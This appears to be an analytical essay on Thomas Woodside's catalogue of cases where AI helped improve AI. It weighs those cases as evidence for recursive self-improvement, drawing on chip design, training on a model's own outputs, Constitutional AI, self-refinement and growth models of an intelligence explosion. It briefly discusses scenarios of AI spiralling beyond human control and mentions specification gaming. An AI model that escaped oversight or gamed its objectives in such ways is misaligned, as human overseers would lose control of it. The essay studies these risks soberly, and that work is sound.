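# Thomas Woodside's "Examples of AI Improving AI" as evidence on recursive self-improvement

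## What Woodside's list is and what he argued from it

*Examples of AI Improving AI* (2023) is a web page with a table of 39 published cases in which researchers used an AI system to improve an AI system, its training data or the hardware it runs on. Thomas Woodside compiled the table, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, hosted it. The table grew out of a spreadsheet that Woodside started in 2022, when he claimed that recursive self-improvement had already begun, although people worried about AI tended to discuss it as something still to come.

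### Intelligence explosions and recursive self-improvement

The background to that claim is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

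Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use models of economic growth to show that an explosion need not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if an input such as computing power or data runs short. Good's argument also covers only a machine that already beats people at everything. It doesn't address the years before, when weaker systems can do only some of the work of AI research. All of Woodside's cases come from those years.

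The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues trace its popularity, and perhaps its origin, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who extended Good's argument in the 2000s. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of the vocabulary since Good, quotes Yudkowsky's account of a "seed AI", a system built to understand and modify itself. It also quotes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where an early AI designs an improved version of itself and the process may repeat until it reaches radical superintelligence. Both Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe an AI working on its own design.

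Writers now use "recursive self-improvement" for quite different things. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham sorted these uses and wrote that everyone agrees the phrase refers to feedback from what models can do to how models get better. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and writers on the forum LessWrong, apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and they add: "We are not there yet." Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes a similar view in TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* (2026). She said that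 AI companies use AI for as much of their work as they can, but that on the classic definition no humans are needed.

Even strict definitions of recursive self-improvement vary. The LessWrong question *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* uses "easy" for the case where AI systems replace human researchers, and "hard" for the case where an AI rebuilds itself in some deeper way than changing its numerical weights, while keeping its memories and goals.

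The loose sense of recursive self-improvement, in which a technology contributes to its own improvement, also has a problem. Cunningham and colleagues observe that it could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Engineers, for example, have used computers to design computers for decades. Cunningham and colleagues therefore drop the phrase as a technical term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning whether AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed.

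### From a forum post to a web page

Woodside published *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* on LessWrong in July 2022. It begins, "Recursive self-improvement is already here." Woodside said the point was far from original and that Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, Jack Clark's newsletter and the AI researcher Yann LeCun had also made it. But he still heard people talk about preparing for "when recursive self-improvement kicks in", as if it hadn't already. He gave seven examples from 2016 to 2022, including the Go program AlphaGo, which improved by playing against itself, and the use of AI to cut the cost of cooling data centres. He put them in a public spreadsheet and invited readers to send more. The format came from Victoria Krakovna's spreadsheet of specification gaming, which collects cases where an AI system satisfies its objective as written but not as intended.

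Readers sent more examples. *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, which Woodside posted on LessWrong on 30 December 2022, lists eleven cases from that year. Woodside found four of them himself, and six other people supplied the other seven.

Woodside also said that it had become common to use the outputs of language models to improve language models, and he thought the trend likely to continue. About half of the eleven cases are of that sort. He pointed out that a lot of the papers came from Google: "Not DeepMind, Google." The company might not have declared that it was aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), but its researchers kept writing papers in which AI sped up AI progress, and Woodside thought it important not to ignore them. Google appears in five of the eleven entries, and DeepMind, then a separate laboratory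 under the same parent company, appears in a sixth. These counts partly reflect how much each company publishes, since a laboratory that kept its methods secret would not appear in a list of papers, however heavily it used AI.

The Center for AI Safety page came after both posts. It was online by 12 April 2023, when Woodside linked to it in a comment elsewhere, and he last updated it on 2 October 2023. He is its author and names thirteen contributors, including all six people who sent in cases for the December post.

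Each of the 39 rows has a number, a short description, the source, the publication date, the authors, their affiliations and the person, if any, who brought the paper to Woodside's attention. Row 30, for example, is an April 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, which Fred Zhang submitted. Its one-line description is that GPT-4 can perform neural architecture search (the automatic design of a network's structure). The list has no column for the size of the improvement or for whether any developer went on to use the method.

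Woodside warned readers that the table was not exhaustive, because AI can improve AI in many subfields and he and his contributors had not been able to review all the recent papers. As in 2022, he asked for cases he had missed.

By 2023 the wording had become more careful. "AI improving AI" is a weaker description than "AI increasing AI progress", since a technique can improve one model without changing the pace of the field. The introduction to the 2023 page also puts "recursive self-improvement" in quotation marks. In it, Woodside attributes to Bostrom, Joseph Carlsmith and Dan Hendrycks the warning that the process, if scaled up, could lead to AI spiralling beyond human control. The page does not repeat his July 2022 argument.

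### The argument of July 2022

That argument is short, and Woodside made it informally. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. AI systems already contribute to AI progress, as the seven examples show.
2. AI that helps to produce better AI is recursive self-improvement, so recursive self-improvement is happening now.
3. It is not the scenario people usually imagine, in which a single system improves itself unencumbered. The present kind relies on humans to make it work, and because humans are slow they currently prevent a sudden runaway (a "foom", in the slang of the forum).
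4. The examples may feel underwhelming, but the start of an exponential often does.
5. AI will automate more and more of the process, and humans will become less and less involved in developing AI. This may feel sudden when it happens, but it will continue something that has already begun.

Recursive self-improvement is "already here" only in the loose sense. Woodside conceded that humans remain necessary, so it has not arrived in Toner's sense. Clark's case shows how much the answer depends on the definition. In 2022 Woodside could cite Clark's newsletter in support of the view that recursive self-improvement had arrived. Four years later, with Claude, Anthropic's model, writing most of the company's code, Clark and Favaro wrote that it had not. AI was contributing far more to AI research by then, but they were applying a stricter test. In a newsletter from the same month, which Cunningham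 quotes, Clark allowed for both a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor by itself, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI laboratories begins to compound.

Woodside argued that some recursive self-improvement is already happening, and that people need to prepare for increasing amounts of it. He acknowledged that it was tempting to dismiss the present kind as not real recursive self-improvement and to think of it as a future event. If AI takes over AI research gradually, there may be no clear day when the process "kicks in", and anyone waiting for that day could wait too long. This is a good reason to watch the process early, but less clearly a reason to call the early and late stages by the same name. One commenter proposed "subcritical" for the kind that exists now, then pointed out that the word assumes a threshold somewhere ahead, which is disputed.

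In a footnote to *AIs accelerating AI research*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) asked why it should matter if language models make researchers more productive, since calculators, search engines and better programming languages have already done so. Cotra answered that AI models could bring bigger and broader gains than other tools, and that the gains could keep growing massively with each jump in scale. That seems the right place to look for a difference, but it is a claim about the size and growth of the effect. Seven examples of AI being useful to AI developers fit about as well with the view that AI is another productivity tool like the calculator.

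Woodside's remark about exponentials answers the objection that the examples look too small to matter. It explains how something large could begin with cases this modest, but it isn't evidence that something large did begin, because a process that later levels off can look just as modest at the start. Woodside presented the last step as an expectation, and events so far have matched it on the narrow point of human involvement. Anthropic says its staff wrote code themselves in 2021 to 2023 and were handing hours of work to autonomous agents by 2026.

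A year after the post, Woodside made the same point in a paper, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). They wrote that AI was increasingly automating parts of the research process, and that this could lead capabilities to grow at increasing rates until humans were no longer the driving force behind AI development. They imagined an AI that writes and thinks as fast as the systems of the time but can also do world-class AI research. Its developers could make 10,000 copies, each working a hundred times faster than a person, and might get decades of progress in a few months. The passage doesn't use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and its argument doesn't depend on it. The conclusion is only that this *could* happen, whereas Woodside wrote "I expect" in the 2022 post.

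### What the list was for and who used it

In the comments on the July post, a reader who had shared the list with safety researchers at DeepMind asked what Woodside mainly intended it for. The reader saw three possible uses: convincing sceptics that recursive self-improvement is real, forecasting AI progress, and finding ways to slow that progress. Woodside replied that he had made it mostly for forecasting. The relevant work was happening in separate research areas, and he didn't think the research community tracked it by default. His second purpose was outreach to people who already cared about AI risk.

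Woodside kept the outreach narrow because evidence that AI can speed up AI might attract people to that work. Neither he nor the reader thought the examples themselves were dangerous, since all of them were public, and he saw no need for the reader to delete a tweet about the list. But he did not want anyone to approach good machine-learning researchers who were applying the technology in some other field and tell them "look at this, AGI soon."

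The first recorded use of the list was for outreach. In January 2023 the newsletter ML & AI Safety Updates (2023) summarised the eleven December cases under the heading "ML improving ML". Its writers assumed that much more such work was unpublished, and then said that, with machine learning at this level, academics and engineers needed good introductions to AI safety. That September someone on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site with much the same readership as LessWrong, linked to the July post in a question asking for the strongest real-world examples to support claims about AI risk.

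The forecaster Tom Davidson also linked to the December post in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (January 2023), which gives the main lessons of a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson was estimating how long takeoff would last, measured as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He expected AI to automate AI research sooner than the economy at large, and one reason he gave, in a footnote, was that AI was already helping with AI R&D. Cases like Woodside's bear only on that premise. Davidson estimated the length of takeoff using a model of growth in computing power, algorithms and spending, then adjusted the results by judgement.

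Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, described in April 2023 how a more gradual version of Good's intelligence explosion might go. Researchers hand a small part of their work to current models, which makes the next generation somewhat easier to build. That generation can do harder and more varied tasks, so researchers hand over more, and each round goes faster than the last. Cotra's evidence that this might be starting was anecdotal. One machine-learning researcher had put off coding tasks for six hours while ChatGPT was down. Cotra added that more systematic data would be welcome. Woodside replied the same day with a link to his page, which he described as a collection of "existing examples of this broad class of things". The description was fair, but the table has no figures on how much time the models saved researchers, which is what Cotra had been asking about.

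## The cases on the list and how they held up

The entries on Woodside's list fall into four groups, according to what the AI system helped to improve: the chips and low-level software that AI runs on, researchers' productivity, the training of models, and the prompts and outputs of existing models. As the list grew, it shifted from the first group towards the last. Four of the seven cases in *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* were about chips, data centres or compilers. In Woodside's final table, six of the ten most recent papers were about writing better prompts or fixing a model's answers.

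The original papers on six of the cases give enough detail to compare them on four points: what improved, whether later systems kept the gain, whether the improved system carried out the next round of improvement, and what people still had to do.

### Chips, compilers and algorithms

NVIDIA makes most of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that neural networks run on. Its entry is about adders, the circuits that add binary numbers. An adder must pass carries from the low digits to the high ones. It can do this one digit at a time, which needs few components but is slow, or it can work on several stretches of the number in parallel and combine the results, which is faster but takes up more of the chip. There are up to 2^465 ways to arrange this work in a 32-bit adder.

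*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) searched these arrangements with reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. The network starts from a standard design and adds or removes one node at a time. A repair step makes sure the result still adds correctly, an engineering tool turns it into a physical circuit, and the network gets a reward for any reduction in area or delay. The largest saving was for a 64-bit adder, which took up 30.2 per cent less area than earlier published designs with the same delay. For 64-bit adders in the middle of the range the saving was 12 to 20 per cent, and for 32-bit adders it was mostly 2 to 8 per cent.

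The researchers also trained a version of the network using a simple formula for area and delay instead of the engineering tool. Its designs beat the older ones on the formula, but some of the older ones were better once the tool had turned all the designs into circuits. The network's success therefore depended on having its designs scored by software that engineers had already built.

According to NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the company's Hopper GPUs contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. An instance is one copy of a design on the chip, and the same design can appear many times. Woodside's list gives the figure as nearly 13,000 circuits, which sounds like 13,000 different designs. NVIDIA gave no figure for how much the circuits improved the chip as a whole.

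NVIDIA has since greatly expanded its use of AI in chip design. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* lists five stages where the company now applies it, including arithmetic circuits. Another stage is adapting a library of 2,500 to 3,000 small standard components to a new manufacturing process. William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* that this used to take eight engineers about ten months and that a reinforcement learning system now does it overnight. He added that AI was still not close to designing a processor by itself.

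Woodside's July 2022 post also has a 2021 entry on Google's use of deep reinforcement learning to optimise its AI accelerators. The date and description fit *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), which covers floorplanning, or deciding where the parts of a chip go. The network places the large components, such as blocks of memory, one at a time on a grid, and an older algorithm then places the small logic cells. The network gets a score only after both steps, and the score is worse the longer the wiring and the more crowded the layout. The researchers first trained the network on up to 20 blocks of existing chips, mainly Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). To lay out a new block, a job that took human experts months, they then trained it further on that block for up to six hours.

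On five TPU blocks, Mirhoseini and colleagues found their layouts better than or comparable to the engineers' on all key measures. The results for single blocks are more mixed. On one, the network's layout took up 16 per cent less area, but its late signals were behind by a total of 170 nanoseconds, compared with 98 for the engineers' version. In a June 2021 update to their blog post *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020) said Google had used the method in production for the next generation of TPUs.

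Outsiders had trouble checking the results. *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, alleges that the Google researchers withheld critical steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to reproduce it. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) used new public benchmarks to compare Google's released code with a strengthened form of simulated annealing, an old search method that tries random changes and becomes less likely over time to keep those that make the result worse. They later extended the study to Google's AlphaChip release and concluded that nobody had yet confirmed how well the method scales or how its pre-training works.

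Goldie, Mirhoseini and their co-author Jeff Dean replied to the critics in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected that an earlier reproduction by Cheng's group had skipped the pre-training, used far less computing power and stopped training too soon. The complaint about pre-training has some force, because in the original experiments a network trained from scratch for 24 hours did worse than a pre-trained one did after 12. But Google pre-trained on its own TPU designs, which outsiders don't have, so the version its researchers defend is the hardest for others to test.

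Google did use the method, but it is unsettled how much better its chips were than those engineers could have made with other tools. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first to treat this placement task as a reinforcement learning problem, but criticises it for learning too little from each attempt.

DeepMind's October 2022 entry is about multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the 4×4 case to 49.

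*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such shortcuts into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts a simpler array, which stands for one multiplication in the final algorithm, and the player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. Every game that reaches all zeros yields a correct algorithm. AlphaTensor, a program adapted from one that had mastered Go and chess, got the 4×4 case down to 47 multiplications.

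This record holds only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1, and neural networks don't normally calculate that way. In ordinary arithmetic, Fawzi and colleagues beat the best known methods for some other sizes, for instance with 76 multiplications instead of 80 for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 one. In a second experiment, closer to AI practice, they rewarded AlphaTensor for short running times on an NVIDIA GPU or a Google TPU. The resulting algorithms ran faster than Strassen's on the chip they were tuned for, but did less well on the other. They timed only single matrix multiplications, not the training of a model.

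Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. In this system, Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. It had also made one routine used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's overall training time by only 1 per cent. Gemini therefore helped to speed up its own training, which AlphaTensor never did.

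Some other entries in this group are less closely connected to AI. Google researchers used machine learning to optimise a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a chip. Woodside admitted in *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress* that this was "less obviously accelerating AI", but he included it because PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, used an earlier version of the compiler and might benefit.

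### Researchers' working time

Woodside put the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot on the July list because he assumed that some AI engineers used it and thought it might help them build AI systems faster, including systems like Copilot. He had found it helpful himself. In December he added Google's finding that code completion made its engineers more productive, again assuming that some of them worked on AI. Neither entry includes evidence about AI research specifically, and controlled trials of coding tools came only later.

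A few entries are closer to research. OpenAI researchers used language models to help people find flaws in other language models. In May 2023, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used language models to help automate machine-learning experiments. In 2022, this kind of help could look like the least significant part of the list. By 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and such help had exceeded anything Woodside had recorded.

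### Training data and feedback

In several entries, a model produces a lot of text, a filter removes the bad parts, and developers train a model on the rest. For STaR, the Google and Stanford work on the December 2022 list, the filter was an answer key. The researchers trained the model on its own worked solutions that reached the right answer.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, used the model's most common answer in place of an answer key. They had PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, answer each question in several reasoning datasets 32 times, showing its working. One example in the paper is to find the total cost of a $10 appetiser, four $20 main courses and a 20 per cent tip. Two of the three sample solutions come to $108, and the third comes to $96 because it leaves out the appetiser. The researchers kept all the solutions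 that led to the most common answer, whether or not it was right, and trained PaLM further on them. The method could tolerate some wrong answers because PaLM was more often correct when most of its attempts agreed.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 74.4 to 82.1 per cent. Both figures come from a vote over many attempts at each question. With only one attempt, PaLM's score rose from 56.5 to 73.5 per cent, almost what the original model scored by voting. Much of the gain therefore came from PaLM learning to do in one attempt what had previously taken dozens. The solutions also helped other models. Training on them raised a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM from 29.7 to 57.4 per cent, slightly above the large model's original score on one attempt.

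People supplied the questions and a few worked examples. When Huang and colleagues had PaLM invent questions from ten real ones, it scored 78.1 per cent by voting, lower than with the real questions. They also did not have the improved PaLM write solutions for a second round.

Later researchers still used majority voting but changed the training method. In TTRL (2025), for example, the majority answer determines the reward in reinforcement learning. The main limitation of this line of work, as described in *Semantic Voting* (2025), is that voting works only when a program can tell that two answers are exactly the same. Voting therefore suits arithmetic and multiple choice, but not essays or open-ended research.

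Anthropic's entry, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022), used an AI instead of people to judge which answers were more harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method at the time, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first. *Constitutional AI* otherwise kept this procedure.

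The researchers first gave a model prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The model answered, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time following a written principle. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. That model then produced pairs of answers to the same prompts, and another model chose the less harmful answer in each pair, again following a principle. This produced 182,831 comparisons with no human labels. People still wrote the 16 principles and 42,496 of the prompts, and the researchers still used 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

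Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. But the test somewhat favoured the new method, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question. The human labels used to train the older model came from a period when the instructions had probably rewarded dodging. With too much training, the new model also answered most of the hostile prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

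Unlike the other cases, Constitutional AI made a model less harmful. That makes the model a better product and perhaps a safer one, but no better at AI research. The method directly helped AI R&D by letting Anthropic use fewer human labels and change its objectives without collecting new labels.

Training on a model's own text and using a model as the judge are now both ordinary practice. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) called synthetic data and AI judges "standard building blocks for frontier models". Their references for synthetic data include Self-Instruct, the last of Woodside's eleven cases from 2022. In Self-Instruct, language models wrote the instructions and sample answers used to teach language models to follow instructions.

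### Prompts and outputs

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) resembles the first stage of Constitutional AI, but without the training. One model writes an answer, comments on it, and rewrites it using the comments, for up to four rounds. In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one by one, comments that this is slow, and switches to the formula N(N+1)/2.

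Across seven tasks, Self-Refine raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. The largest gain was in dialogue writing, where GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 per cent, but GPT-4 also judged the results. Gains shrank with each round. On a task that required fitting up to 30 given words into a sentence, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 in the first round, then to 46.7 and 49.7.

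In maths there was almost no gain. GPT-4 went from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1. The models were bad at detecting their own mistakes, and in 94 per cent of cases ChatGPT commented that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. This suggests the models could often correct an error once told about it.

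Jie Huang and colleagues reported a worse result later that year in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). When they asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school maths problems without any outside check, its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the outside check happens during training.

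*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classes Self-Refine as a way of using more computing power on an answer. That description is fair because the model's weights don't change, so the next user starts with the same model. The prompt-improvement methods on the list, such as DeepMind's use of a language model to evolve better prompts with a genetic algorithm (September 2023), also leave the weights unchanged. A good prompt can be saved and reused, but it may not help much with a different model.

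### The six cases compared

| Case | What improved | Did later systems keep the gain? | Did the improved system do the next round? | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's circuits | Size and speed of adders | Yes, in Hopper GPUs | No | Built the scoring tools; designed the rest of the chip |
| Google's chip layout | Layout time; the gain in quality is disputed | Yes, in TPUs | No | Designed the components; chose the training blocks |
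| AlphaTensor | Number of multiplications; speed on particular chips | No reported use in training; AlphaEvolve took up the problem by other means | No | Invented the game and its scoring |
| Majority-vote training | Scores on reasoning tests | Yes, in smaller models; later methods reuse the vote | Not tried | Supplied questions and worked examples |
| Constitutional AI | Harmlessness; less human labelling | Yes, as a training method | Once, between the two stages | Wrote principles and prompts; judged helpfulness |
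| Self-Refine | Individual answers | No | No, the same model revised each draft | Wrote the instructions and examples |

NVIDIA's and Google's chips feed back into AI only indirectly. A better GPU lets anyone train any network a little more cheaply, including the next one that designs circuits, but it doesn't make that network better at designing circuits. Constitutional AI comes closer to a feedback loop, because the model from the first stage wrote the answers for the second, but the process ended after the second stage.

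Two other entries are real loops. In June 2023 Bousmalis and colleagues at DeepMind published RoboCat, a model that controls robot arms. They fine-tuned it on a new task, had it generate data by practising, and used the data to train a new version of the base model, which could then go through the same steps. The other loop is self-play in AlphaGo and its variants, the oldest kind of case on the list, in which each improved player generates the games that the next one learns from. These players learn to win at a board game, which doesn't help build AI. DeepMind applied the method to matrix multiplication in AlphaTensor, but human researchers had to invent a new game and design a new network to play it.

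## What a list of cases can show about an intelligence explosion

By 2022 AI was already helping people to build better AI, and no intelligence explosion had followed. Readers of *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* disagreed in the comments about whether this favoured a slow takeoff, in which AI takes over research gradually, or was equally consistent with a fast one.

### The argument in the comments

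The first commenter said Woodside's examples fit continuous models of progress, in which AI contributes a little to AI development at first, then 60 per cent of the improvements, then 90, then 99.5, until people are no longer involved. A reader who was "like 50%" a believer in fast takeoff replied that people who expect a fast takeoff weren't surprised by the examples either.

Critics of fast takeoff gave two reasons to count the examples against it. The first was that an explosion could have come as soon as AI began to work on AI under fast takeoff, but not under slow takeoff, so the absence of one was more likely under slow takeoff. The second was that fast takeoff implies fewer AI-driven gains before the explosion, so any gains without an explosion favour slow takeoff.

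The defender of fast takeoff rejected both. Nobody on that side had expected the minor productivity gains of 2022 to set off an intelligence explosion. The two camps disagreed about how sharply progress would accelerate, not about how far AI had advanced by then.

By Bayes' rule, evidence shifts the odds between two theories according to how likely that evidence was under each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking fast and slow takeoff equally likely, then learns that by July 2022 AI had brought modest gains and no explosion. If this was 90 per cent likely under slow takeoff and 60 per cent likely under fast takeoff, the reader's belief in fast takeoff should fall from 50 per cent to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), which is 40 per cent. If it was 85 per cent likely under fast takeoff, belief should fall only to about 49 per cent.

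The argument is about whether the true figure is closer to 60 or 85, and neither side had named a number in advance. One critic complained that supporters of fast takeoff had said little concrete about what would surprise them. The defender had once spent about an hour with Cotra and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who both favour the slow model, looking for disagreements about the next five years, and found it hard. The examples are weak evidence either way because both theories allow for a period of small gains.

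Adding more examples doesn't help much, because the cases aren't independent. Once a reader knows that researchers are using language models to improve prompts, another paper about it is no surprise under either theory. A reader who treated each of the 39 cases on the final list as separate evidence, with the same 60-to-90 ratio, would lower the probability of fast takeoff from one in two to about one in seven million, which is absurd. It would be more useful to know, for instance, whether each generation of AI speeds up research by more than the last one did.

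### What the list leaves out

Woodside's table includes only cases where the AI system helped. A team that tried and failed to design a network with a language model would have no row, so the table can't show how often such attempts fail.

The number of rows also depends on who is looking for cases. Zach Stein-Perlman submitted three of the ten most recent papers. Some of the cases Woodside added in December 2022 were older than his July post, so the list grew partly because people found existing work. But relying on publications can also understate how much AI is used. A reader of *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress* commented that published papers are only a fraction of what is happening and probably somewhat out of date. The list may therefore make AI look too reliable as a research tool while missing most of its use.

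A growing count of cases doesn't necessarily mean that AI is contributing more. Suppose that one AI paper in a hundred uses AI to improve AI, and that the people compiling a list find a tenth of those papers. With 10,000 papers a year, they find 10 cases. If the field grows to 20,000 papers a year and more volunteers raise the share they find to a fifth, the list gains 40 cases a year, even though still only one paper in a hundred uses AI to improve AI.

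Even a complete list that gave the size of each gain would not show how much total effort, in people and computing power, went into AI research over the same period. If effort triples while progress stays at the same pace, progress is getting harder, and AI's help may only be making up for the added difficulty.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback has to be. Their model is about algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to the same level. In the basic version, the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Three elasticities then matter:

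- *a* is the percentage change in the rate of new algorithmic improvements when efficiency is already 1 per cent higher. Past discoveries can raise it by making new ones easier, or lower it by using up the easy ones.
- *b* is the percentage change in that rate when AI capability is 1 per cent higher.
- *c* is the percentage change in AI capability when algorithmic efficiency is 1 per cent higher.

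Acceleration sustains itself when *a* + (*b* × *c*) is greater than 1. The threshold is 1 because if a 1 per cent rise in efficiency increases the flow of improvements by less than 1 per cent, each month's improvements are a smaller percentage of the total, and growth slows. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1. Studies of software and AI algorithms have also found that past progress isn't enough by itself to sustain acceleration, so the outcome depends on *b* × *c*, the loop through AI capability.

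The table gives three invented cases, all starting with efficiency growing at 5 per cent a month.

| Case | *a* | *b* × *c* | Sum | Monthly growth after efficiency doubles | After it doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Below the threshold | 0.3 | 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Above the threshold | 0.3 | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 | 1.2 | 5.7% | 6.6% |

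In the middle case, AI makes progress faster than it would otherwise be, but progress still slows down unless someone adds researchers or computing power. A list like Woodside's could grow just as quickly in this case as in the last one, because it shows only that *b* × *c* is above zero.

The cases of NVIDIA's circuits and Google's chip layouts don't show even that. They belong to a different feedback loop, in which AI improves hardware, and the basic condition excludes this loop by holding computing power fixed.

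Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold using a "reproduction number", the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Feedback counts only to the extent that it carries over into the next system. Self-Refine, for example, improves a model's answers without changing the model, so it contributes nothing directly. Burtsev also shows that AI research as a whole can be above the threshold even when every laboratory is below it, if improvements pass between laboratories easily enough.

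In Burtsev's model, the speed of progress isn't enough to tell whether the feedback is above the threshold. Heavy spending can produce fast progress when the feedback is below it, and a system just above the threshold may at first accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice.

Crossing the threshold does not guarantee an explosion either. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity at a fixed date. It does so only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation of AI took half as long to build as the one before, starting at 12 months, an endless series of generations would fit into two years. But training a new model takes time, however good the ideas behind it are. If no generation could take less than three months, at most four could be built in any year.

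### How strong the loop is now

To compare the threshold with real data, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Across past models, tripling training compute has been associated with a rise of about 7 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency would have the same effect. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so it takes three times the effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 7 points must therefore roughly triple effective research, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

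Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7. On this calculation, Anthropic would have met the condition if moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain is estimated at 9 per cent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 is 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. The gain over those 16 points would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

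Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People's own tasks are also only part of research, so the gain to research as a whole should be smaller. The figure comes from Anthropic's report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it isn't quite comparable with the 16 points.

The 15 per cent threshold could also be too high. It relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithms were improving threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of tenfold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and even the 9 per cent estimate would exceed it. But research effort may have been growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold.

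### Bottlenecks and spurts

These elasticities can change as AI improves, and the loop weakens if something else that research needs becomes scarce. Cunningham and colleagues discuss several possible bottlenecks, one of which is that AI agents may lack research "taste", the judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. More agents would then add little without more people to direct them.

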